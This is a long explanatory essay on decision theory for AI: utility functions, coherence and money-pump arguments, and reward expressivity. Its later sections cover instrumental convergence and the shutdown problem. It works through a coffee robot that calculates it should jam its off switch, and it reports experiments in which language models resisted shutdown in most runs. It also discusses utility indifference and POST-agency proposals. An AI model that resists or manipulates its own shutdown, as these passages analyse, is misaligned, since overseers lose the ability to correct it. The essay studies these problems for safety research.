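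The same reviewer doubted that working with events makes uncomputable preferences manageable in general. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button at step n if the program halts at that step. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. No program can compute that number, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary accuracy, so the agent can't compute the expected utility either.

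Asked why the essay discussed computability, Demski explained that he had combined several separate points into "a false dichotomy for illustration". One can define utility on events without thinking that any worthwhile utility function is uncomputable, or on worlds without requiring the function to be computable. The strongest argument for events seems to concern what an agent has to be able to evaluate. A robot can compare "the coffee arrives" with "the vase breaks" without representing a whole universe, but someone still has to define those events, for example by deciding whether decaf counts as coffee.

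### What a reward can express

In practice, designers usually write a reward function, which scores the agent at each step, and rarely write a utility function over histories or events. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on earlier steps. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising expected total reward.

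*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows which behaviours she would accept from a learning agent and looks for a Markov reward that makes exactly those behaviours optimal. Sometimes no such reward exists. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid may pick any direction but should always move in that direction, and the state records only its position.

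Suppose, for example, that the coffee robot's designer wants it to return by the corridor it took on the way out, but doesn't mind which corridor that is. Let a and b be the rewards for going out by the left and right corridors, and c and d the rewards for coming back by them. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

| | Back by the left | Back by the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out by the left** | a + γc | a + γd |
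| **Out by the right** | b + γc | b + γd |

To express the preference, both matching trips must score higher than both mixed trips. But the scores of the two matching trips add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the scores of the two mixed trips, so no choice of rewards can express the preference.

Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable behaviours became more varied. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that there is none. Even when each of several environments has a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

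A list of Markov rewards can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic behaviours has a list of rewards that characterises it, though the paper gives no algorithm for checking its conditions. Similarly, several utility functions together can represent incomplete preferences.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories rather than acceptable behaviours. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward always exists in a trivial sense. We can reward each step with the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, so that the rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. But this reward depends on everything that has happened, so the agent or its designer may have to remember the whole history to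 calculate it.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues show that the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·h be the history that begins with t and continues with h. The axiom requires that for any two histories g and h,

u(t·g) − u(t·h) = γ(t) · (u(g) − u(h)),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it.

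Promises can break this rule. Suppose the robot normally prefers bringing tea to bringing coffee, with utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, but prefers coffee by 0.3 if it has first promised to bring coffee. If the promise is step t, γ(t) would have to be −3 to change coffee's utility minus tea's from −0.1 to 0.3. No Markov reward can represent this preference if the robot's later observations are the same whether or not it made the promise.

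The designer can solve this by changing what the robot observes. If a note stays on the robot's screen until it has kept the promise, the designer can simply reward it for delivering coffee while the note is showing. Similarly, the designer can solve the corridor problem by recording in the state which way the robot went out. But the designer then has to anticipate which parts of the past should matter, and the number of possible states can double with every yes-or-no fact that the robot has to remember.

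## Whether a capable agent must have a utility function

An agent might end up with a utility function even if its designers never wrote one. Steve Omohundro argued for this in a 2007 talk (Self-Aware Systems, 2007). He listed several kinds of AI system then in use, from neural networks to theorem-provers, and predicted that self-improvement would turn them all into rational economic agents. His reason was that each would remove any weakness that could deprive it of resources or destroy it. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) traces the resulting design to von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he predicts more cautiously that such systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

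The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, leaves out self-improvement and asks what any agent must do to avoid defeating its own aims. Put together, these ideas make up the *coherence argument*:

1. If an agent does not act as though it maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that will certainly leave it worse off.
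2. Sufficiently capable agents will not accept such a series of trades.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as though they maximise expected utility.

"Worse off" here means worse by the agent's own preferences. One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. The claim is that a capable agent will never follow a dominated strategy. The conclusion is only about how the agent behaves.

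### A pump for circular preferences

The robot with circular preferences prefers A (coffee, vase whole) to C (no coffee, vase whole), C to B (coffee, vase broken), and B to A. Suppose it has $1.00, which it would rather keep, but it will pay a cent to get an outcome it prefers. A trader arranges for it to get C, then makes three offers.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | $0.99 |
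| 2 | A | B | $0.98 |
| 3 | B | C | $0.97 |

The robot prefers what it gets to what it gives up each time, so it accepts all three offers and ends up back at C with three cents less. The trader can repeat this 33 times, leaving the robot with one cent. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

Circular preferences can harm an agent even if nobody profits from them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Omohundro: someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

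This particular pump only works on a robot that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the robot knows that all three offers are coming. If it accepts B, it will then swap B for C, so accepting the second trade would leave it with C instead of A, and it prefers A. It therefore makes the first trade and refuses the second. It has paid one cent and ends up with A, which it prefers to the C it started with.

A different series catches the robot even if it looks ahead. The trader offers three choices in order:

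- take A for one cent, or continue
- take C for free, or continue
- take either A or B for free

At the last choice, the robot would take B. The second choice is then effectively between C and B, so it would take C. The first choice is then between A for a cent and C for free, so it would pay the cent for A. But it could have had A for free by continuing twice. To avoid the loss, it would have to choose A over B at the end, against its own preference.

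### A pump for missing preferences

The undecided robot prefers B+ (B with hotter coffee) to B, but has a gap between C and each of them. Suppose it starts with B+. The trader offers C in exchange, and the robot accepts, since it prefers neither. The trader then offers B for C, and the robot accepts for the same reason. It now has B, when it could have kept B+ by doing nothing.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of pump in 1997. It is weaker than the pump for cycles because the robot's preferences allow each swap but don't require it. If the robot tosses a coin to decide on each offer, it ends up with B a quarter of the time.

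The losses can grow if the trader keeps offering swaps. After swapping C for B, the robot may accept a version of C with a small scratch on the vase, then a version of B with slightly cooler coffee, and so on. The robot has no preference between the two options in each swap, yet its outcomes get steadily worse.

### What the theorems assume

Supporters of the coherence argument often cite a family of mathematical results to justify its first premise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of them establishes the premise.

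The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker all assume completeness as an axiom, and none of them is about losses. Other results do concern losses, but they constrain beliefs. For example, Yudkowsky considers someone who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails a probability of 70%. We offer them 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They calculate that the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose 0.2 apples. These *Dutch book* arguments give an agent a reason to have consistent probabilities, but they don't require its preferences to be complete.

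Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is the *complete class theorem*, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also notes that the examples in his essay are intuitive arguments, not proofs. The corridor problem gives some idea of how the theorem works. Suppose the robot doesn't know which corridor the vase is in, and that A is worth 1, B 0 and C 0.4.

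| | Vase on the left | Vase on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Go left** | 0 | 1 |
| **Go right** | 1 | 0 |
| **Toss a coin** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Stay at the dock** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Tossing a coin dominates staying, because it is better wherever the vase is. Staying also never maximises expected utility, because whatever probability the robot gives to the vase being on the left, one of the two corridors has an expected utility of at least 0.5. If C were worth 0.6, nothing in the table would dominate staying, and staying would be the best option for a robot that thought the two locations equally likely. Wald's theorem shows that a policy is not dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a probability above zero.

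This result connects domination with expected utility, but it requires a number in every cell of the table. No single set of numbers can represent the preferences of a robot with a gap between B and C. Thornley argues that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent must have them.

Yudkowsky replied that a rock also avoids dominated strategies, because it wants nothing, but that this tells us little about powerful agents. He asked for a concrete example of an agent that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies but does not fit the theory. Thornley answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. He then described an agent with a gap in its preferences like the undecided robot's. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do.

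### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down.

With this policy, the undecided robot can still start with B+ and swap it for C. But it has now turned down B+, so when the trader offers B, it refuses and keeps C, and the pump fails. If the robot instead starts with C, it has turned down nothing better than B, so it may swap C for B.

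This seems to be the concrete case Yudkowsky asked for. The robot will swap B+ for C on one day and C for B on another. No agent that maximised a single utility function over these outcomes could make both swaps and still prefer B+ to B. Yet the robot never ends up with something worse than an outcome it gave up.

Taken alone, each day's behaviour fits some utility function. On the first day the robot acts like a maximiser that cares more about the vase, and on the second like one that cares more about coffee. This may account for part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky said he cared about domination, not about whether a utility function could represent the agent. Someone who watched only one series of trades might be unable to tell the undecided robot from a utility maximiser.

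Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would turn down X to reach a choice between Y and Z only if at least one of them was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules out Y and the agent must choose Z. The agent can't prefer Y to Z, because then both would be worse than X and it would not have turned down X.

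The circular robot gets no such guarantee, because its strict preferences are not transitive. It can escape the second series of offers only by taking A when it prefers B.

The policy can harm an agent that doesn't know what options it will have later. In the discussion of *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a commenter imagines someone who turns down a first suitor, likes every later one less, and so never marries. Thornley thinks that if an agent does badly because it couldn't foresee its options, we can blame its lack of knowledge instead of its preferences.

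The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), using a pump like the one above. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. On this view, the robot has no reason to refuse B now just because it gave up B+ earlier. If both swaps are permissible, a rational agent could make them both and end up worse off with nothing in return. Gustafsson concludes that the missing preference must be at fault.

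Even if he is right, his conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do. An engineer can give a robot a memory of the options it turned down whether or not philosophers consider this rational. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they don't straightforwardly apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

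### Consistent prices

Yudkowsky has another argument that doesn't depend on a trader. He imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. One option is a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child, and another is $10,000 of hygiene training that saves an expected 100 lives. If the administrator pays for the transplant but not the training, he could save more people with the same money. To avoid such waste, he must choose as though he had set a consistent price on a life, though he may never think of one, and options too large for his remaining budget complicate this.

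The undecided robot can waste opportunities in a similar way. Suppose fetching coffee carries a 30% risk of breaking a vase on Monday and a 10% risk of breaking another on Tuesday. On each day, the robot has no preference between going and staying at its dock. If it goes on Monday and stays on Tuesday, it gets one coffee at a 30% risk. The robot would have preferred to go only on Tuesday and get one coffee at a 10% risk.

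Thornley's policy prevents this mistake if the robot knows both risks in advance and applies the policy to whole plans. By going on Monday, the robot turns down the plan of going only on Tuesday. Staying home on Tuesday would leave it worse off than that plan, so the policy requires it to go. It then behaves as though a coffee were worth at least a 30% risk to a vase. The more such choices the robot has to combine, the more its behaviour may resemble that of an agent with a fixed trade-off between coffees and vases.

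One of Thornley's critics suggested that an agent with a gap in its preferences would differ only slightly from a utility maximiser. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps might behave quite differently from a utility maximiser.

### Keeping to a plan

In March 2026, discussion among AI safety researchers focused on a different axiom, independence. Yudkowsky argues for it with a money pump based on a version of the Allais choices. Someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. We tell them that a coin toss will decide whether they play. A switch, currently set to the certain million, determines which prize they play for.

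Before the toss, they are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a cent to move the switch to the larger prize. If they win the toss, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move it back, and have lost two cents. If they lose the toss, they get nothing, as they would have anyway, and have lost one cent.

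An agent that looks ahead will realise it would later move the switch back, so it leaves the switch alone. This avoids paying two cents for nothing, but the agent ends up with a plan it likes less than another available plan. It would also pay an extra cent to have someone lock the switch on the larger prize, although it could get the same result for free by not touching the switch again.

A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. It pays one cent to move the switch and never moves it back, so it violates independence without a sure loss. Gustafsson objects to resolute choice partly because the agent may have to act against its preferences at the time. Here, after a favourable toss, the agent has to give up a guaranteed million that it now prefers. Thornley's policy seems easier to defend, because the undecided robot has no preference between C and B to override.

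### Looking for a theorem

A theorem weaker than the first premise is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any world to any other, and the price is negative if it would demand payment. Suppose also that it never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it began. If it would pay to switch from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to switch from Z to X. Otherwise someone could profit by moving it from X to Y to Z and back to X.

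A critic offered this to Thornley as an example of a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. It assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every pair of worlds.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* attempts to state the stronger result precisely. It describes games in which a player receives information and acts over an unlimited number of turns, and some outcomes may not be comparable. The conjecture is that every strategy is dominated by another unless it maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the player's preferences.

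The essay gives a counterexample to the claim that every undominated choice maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. Someone has secretly chosen a whole number. The player can refuse to play, or can name a number and win unless it is the secret one. The player prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing. Nothing dominates refusing, because any number the player names could be the secret one. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility for any probabilities or utilities. For example, if winning has a utility of 1, refusing 0 and losing −1,000,000, then naming a number is better than refusing when that number's probability is below 1 in 1,000,001. At most 1,000,001 numbers can have a probability that high or higher, so naming any of the infinitely many others is better than refusing.

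A commenter objected that a player who refuses every good bet because losing is possible still seems to be making a mistake. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that an agent should think in terms of odds, which is what the theorem was meant to justify.

According to the essay, the conjecture holds for single-turn games by Wald's theorem. This presumably requires a limit on the options in that turn, since the same counterexample would apply if a player could name any whole number. The essay leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

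### Exploitable and exploited

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales doubts both premises. He rejects the first because of continuity. The robot that would accept no risk, however small, of knocking someone down the stairs would pay a cent to remove a 10% risk and the same cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. It gets something it values for its money, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though the second payment may seem excessive. Bales suspects that an argument from exploitation does work for completeness, at least if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

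He disputes the second premise on the grounds that being exploitable does no harm unless someone takes advantage of it. To exploit a robot's circular preferences about a rare mineral, a trader would have to know about them and have some of the mineral. Consistent preferences would also give the robot little protection from someone determined to take its resources. Fraudsters usually rely on false information, and investors profit from people who understand the market less well, so neither needs a victim with circular preferences.

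Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into something else, such as teaching the system about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, though the agent may be able to approximate it.

An agent may even have a reason to keep its inconsistencies. Suppose the robot with circular preferences designs a successor and reverses only the preference for B over A. The successor ranks A first, C second and B last. It will pay to swap B for A, which the original robot considers a waste of money because it prefers B.

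Companies provide some evidence that competition does not remove every inconsistency. They face strong commercial pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles in the same way as the robot with three voting modules. Bales infers that either the cycles rarely do much harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. In response to Omohundro's argument, *AI prediction case study 5* similarly points out that even if an agent would lose resources in certain circumstances, it will not necessarily be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

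Bales thinks a weaker version of the second premise is plausible. Development may push AI systems towards consistent preferences, particularly in situations they meet often and where others are likely to exploit them. Grace (2021) defends a similar claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. On this view, a robot that trades with people every day would probably lose any cyclic preferences over the goods it trades, but it might keep cyclic preferences over outcomes that nobody ever offers it.

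Thornley can accept that capable agents will avoid sure losses, because he rejects the first premise. Bales rejects both premises as stated. Yudkowsky defends the argument but acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He predicts that a sufficiently powerful AI will look coherent to us, because any mistakes it still makes will be too subtle for people to notice. Even if he is right, we will learn little from this coherence unless we also limit what the utility function can depend on, since any behaviour fits some utility function over histories.

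The argument against circular preferences holds up best against these objections, at least where an agent repeatedly faces choices in which such preferences leave it worse off. The argument against missing preferences is much weaker, because an agent can avoid the known money pump by remembering what it has turned down. A capable AI could therefore rank many outcomes consistently but leave others unranked, and no single utility function would then represent its preferences.

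## What a utility function predicts about an advanced agent

An AI system may leave some outcomes unranked, but researchers who try to forecast what advanced systems will do often assume a complete utility function. One reason is that a utility function over outcomes, combined with the agent's beliefs and abilities, predicts its choices in situations nobody has observed.

Suppose people in an office watch the coffee robot walk up and down the corridors for a year and then fit it with an arm. Knowing that "it usually goes left" doesn't help them predict how it will use the arm. But if they know that it prefers A (coffee, vase whole) to B (coffee, vase broken), they can predict that it will lift the vase aside when there is no room to walk around it.

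Much of the interest in such predictions concerns one particular ability, control over the robot's own off switch.

### The robot and its switch

The coffee-first robot values A at 1 and C (no coffee, vase whole) at 0.4. It believes there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off on the way to the kitchen, which would result in C. Otherwise it will get A. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth

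0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

The robot could also jam the switch. The effort lowers its utility by 0.05, but it then gets A for certain, so jamming has an expected utility of 0.95. A robot that maximises expected utility will jam the switch.

Its utility function doesn't mention survival. Preventing shutdown is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else it values. If p is the chance of shutdown and c the cost of preventing it, the robot jams the switch whenever

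p(U(A) − U(C)) > c.

The left side is 0.18, so the robot would accept any loss smaller than that. If it expected staying on to lead to D, the difference would be negative, and it would accept a loss to have someone switch it off.

Thornley proved a general version in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out and criticises it. In the theorem, an agent can press a shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The agent will reliably prevent pressing if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to get with it pressed. The theorem assumes transitivity, a weakened form of independence, and an agent that plans by predicting its own later choices. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference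 itself.

A designer could try to make that last assumption false by giving the robot an aversion to interfering with the switch. If the aversion lowered the value of jamming by another 0.2, to 0.75, the robot would leave the switch alone. But a fixed aversion is too small when the stakes are high enough. If A were worth 10 and C were worth 4, leaving the switch alone would be worth 8.2 and jamming it 9.75, so the robot would jam it.

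An aversion to resisting shutdown is also hard to specify. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it stays on by manipulating its user, but not if it stays on because its user is satisfied.

### The same means for different ends

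The calculation used only the fact that the robot prefers A to C. A robot that delivers post or waters plants would have a similar reason to jam its switch. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with many different goals would try to protect themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*: some means improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them.

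*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this thesis. For example, suppose shutdown always results in C, and a robot that stays on can choose among A, B and D. There are 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes. C comes first in six of them, and A, B or D comes first in the other 18, so a randomly chosen ranking gives the robot a reason to stay on three times in four.

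Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If we draw the value of each outcome at random between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in C gets ½ on average, while one that can pick the best of A, B and D gets ¾. By this measure, shutdown reduces the robot's power, whatever its goals are.

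The theorems require several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards attach to states.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it makes no mistakes in pursuing its reward.
- One choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the futures available after the other choice, with the states relabelled.

To determine what "most reward functions" favour, we take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each choice.

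The three-to-one result also assumes that the robot cares about where it ends up in the long run. If it cares only about the next state, and has to pass through a hallway to reach A, B or D, it compares C with the hallway. A random ranking favours each half the time.

### Why histories break the result

The result also depends on what the utility function ranges over. As an earlier section explained, any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, even that of a robot that walks to its switch and turns itself off. So if we know only that a robot maximises a utility function over histories, we can't predict anything about how it will treat the switch.

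Counting histories gives no bias towards staying on either. Suppose a robot that stays on will go to one of three rooms at each of two further steps, which gives nine possible sequences of rooms. If it shuts down, it stays where it is, so there is only one sequence. A random ranking of these ten sequences favours staying on nine times in ten.

If the utility function depends on the robot's commands as well as its location, a random ranking favours staying on only half the time. In the standard model, a robot that has shut down can still select commands, though they have no effect. It can therefore produce nine different histories, as many as a robot that stays on.

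Few people would design a robot to care which useless commands it issues after shutdown. But the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility does not rule out such preferences, so the prediction relies on our ruling them out separately.

### How much the counting tells us

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what to expect from an agent whose desires were chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality favours options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

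The coffee robot illustrates how these biases depend on details. Staying on had an advantage because the robot could choose among A, B and D. Suppose instead that it gets one of the three at random, with equal probability. If we again draw the utilities at random between 0 and 1, C is better than this gamble half the time, so the advantage of staying on disappears.

The bias against chance can be small. For example, an agent might have three options, two with certain results and one that is a coin toss between two other outcomes. With random utilities, the coin toss is the best option 7 times in 24, or about 29% of the time, compared with a third if there were no bias.

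*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a more basic objection to Turner and colleagues, which is that an agent acts on the values it actually has, so what most shuffled versions of those values would favour doesn't tell us much about how it will behave. This seems right about a robot whose preferences we know. The counting argument is more relevant when we don't know them, but even then we need some reason to think that training resembles a random draw of values.

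Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to supply a link to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the reward functions under which an agent's trained behaviour would be optimal. If a new situation leads only to states outside the training data, training does not determine the rewards of those states. A function that favours shutdown there must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states produces a function that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. With n such states to swap with, at least n out of every n + 1 functions favour staying on, or at least three in four when n is 3.

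We can treat these fractions as probabilities only if we assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any function that fits. Thorstad finds this implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned what theft is. Brown and Young's results partly support him, since their maze agents also carried preferences over to unfamiliar objects. But the agent that ignored a relocated coin carried over the wrong preference.

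Thorstad also objects that an agent may have several goals, and that these may conflict over whether to resist shutdown. Staying on may help a robot deliver coffee but conflict with its respect for people's wishes, so we can't infer that it will resist shutdown without knowing how much weight each goal has. Arguments about existential risk require the stronger claim that agents would resist even when their own actions were about to cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would also interfere with many goals.

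Requests also provide information. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, the coffee robot may learn from a shutdown request that something is wrong. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed building agents that treat such requests as evidence about how best to achieve their goals. Let q be the probability, given the request, that continuing would lead to D, which the robot values at 0. Complying is worth 0.4 and resisting is worth (1 − q) − 0.05, so the robot complies if q is above 0.55.

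This only works if the robot's goals are close enough to ours. A robot that ranked D first would take the same request as a sign that it was about to succeed. Thorstad replies that we need an argument for expecting agents so unconcerned with people that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair demand for catastrophes. But the robot that compared 0.95 with 0.82 wasn't planning any harm and had no reason to think it was causing any.

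### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments so far give mixed evidence. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, still managed to answer later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

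Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models that they could shut themselves down by requesting the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the model. If the models had resisted because they valued staying on, we might have expected this explanation to have no effect or to increase the resistance. The original results may therefore be due more to conflicting instructions than to an instrumental goal. They also come from a single kind of task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes widening the range by turning any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

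### Paying the robot to accept shutdown

If a robot jams its off switch because it would lose 0.6 utility by shutting down, a designer could compensate it for the loss. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, *utility indifference*, in 2010. He later applied it to agents that learn their values, which may have a reason to interfere with their own learning.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is equally unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right. Suppose it judges all its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If it asks, it will then either bake one cake (worth 0.5) or cause three deaths (worth 1.5), for an average of 1, so it causes the deaths without asking.

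If the agent judges each future by the values it would have in that future, asking is worth 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again prefers not to ask. Armstrong wants an agent that pursues one utility function before its values change and another afterwards, and that gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined this approach to shutdown in *Corrigibility* (2015). Let Uₙ be the robot's normal utility function and Uₛ the one that applies if someone presses the switch. The combined function is

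- Uₙ if nobody presses the switch
- Uₛ + θ if someone does

where the compensation θ is

θ = E[Uₙ | not pressed] − E[Uₛ | pressed].

E is the expected value conditional on what follows the bar. For the coffee robot, θ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The table compares this compensation with amounts that are too low or too high, assuming that the robot can also press its own switch, which lowers its utility by 0.05.

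| Compensation θ | Leave the switch alone | Jam it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| **0.6** | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **0.9** | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

With the correct amount, the robot gets 1.0 whether or not someone presses the switch, so it has no reason to use resources to bring about either result. With 0.9, it prefers to shut down, and if it couldn't reach the switch, it might break a vase to make someone press it.

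An agent that seeks its own shutdown may be fairly safe, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that it isn't very useful if it shuts down instead of working. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have suggested letting such an agent shut down only by doing useful work.

The compensation doesn't have to be exactly 0.6 in this example, because both kinds of interference reduce the robot's utility. The robot leaves the switch alone for any θ between about 0.43 and 0.67. But if interference reduces utility by only 0.005, the range shrinks to between about 0.58 and 0.61. A more capable robot would probably lose less utility by interfering, so the compensation would need to be more accurate. A designer can calculate the compensation for a robot with an explicit utility function, but a neural network has no obvious place to insert such a formula.

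### What an indifferent robot neglects

Even exact compensation does not meet all the requirements Soares and colleagues set. They wanted an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and preserves its programmers' ability to shut it down as it changes.

If we substitute the formula for θ into the robot's expected utility, everything about the pressed case cancels out and leaves

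E[Uₙ | not pressed].

The robot therefore evaluates every plan as though nobody will press the switch. Suppose the wire to the switch has frayed and repairing it would reduce the robot's utility by 0.01. Its expected utility is 1.0 without the repair and 0.99 with it, so it leaves the wire frayed. It would run over the wire to save a little time. It is as indifferent to the switch as the other robot was to the vase it broke to save one second. It may also build a helper without a switch, if building a switch takes extra work.

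The condition "not pressed" also gives the robot an incentive to control when the switch is pressed. Suppose the coffee machine is broken half the time, so a robot that stays on gets A half the time and C half the time, for an average utility of 0.7. The robot could arrange in advance for someone to press the switch whenever the machine is broken. The switch would then stay unpressed only when the machine works, so the expected utility given no press would rise to 1. The compensation would raise the pressed case to 1 as well. The robot would give up as much as 0.3 in utility for this arrangement, although it produces no extra coffee. Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*.

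### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's proposal starts from a weakness of indifference. Any small improvement to one option upsets it, so Thornley argues that a designer relying on it would have to keep the options exactly balanced. Suppose a robot is indifferent between shutting down at noon after delivering five coffees and shutting down at 6 p.m. after delivering twelve. If it discovers that it could deliver thirteen coffees by 6 p.m., it prefers the later shutdown and may resist the earlier one. If it discovers that it could deliver six coffees by noon, it prefers the earlier shutdown.

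A preferential gap doesn't have this problem, because improving one outcome need not make the agent prefer it to the other. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to satisfy a condition he calls *POST*, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a history that ends in shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A robot that satisfies POST might prefer thirteen coffees with shutdown at six to twelve coffees with shutdown at six, but it has no preference between either of these and five coffees with shutdown at noon.

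The gap also has to be unlimited, meaning that no number of extra coffees should make a POST agent prefer the later shutdown. The undecided robot's gap in the earlier example was limited, because the robot would prefer B to C if B improved enough.

Thornley uses "preference" in a behavioural sense. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses randomly between them. This raises the worry that a POST agent would sometimes resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between trajectory lengths that are certain. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to each possible time of shutdown, so it chooses between lotteries.

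He then adds a condition that he expects competent agents to satisfy, which is that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If you have no preference among the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to rig the spin. Together with POST and some further conditions, this implies *neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different times of shutdown.

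Suppose jamming the switch takes as long as making one coffee.

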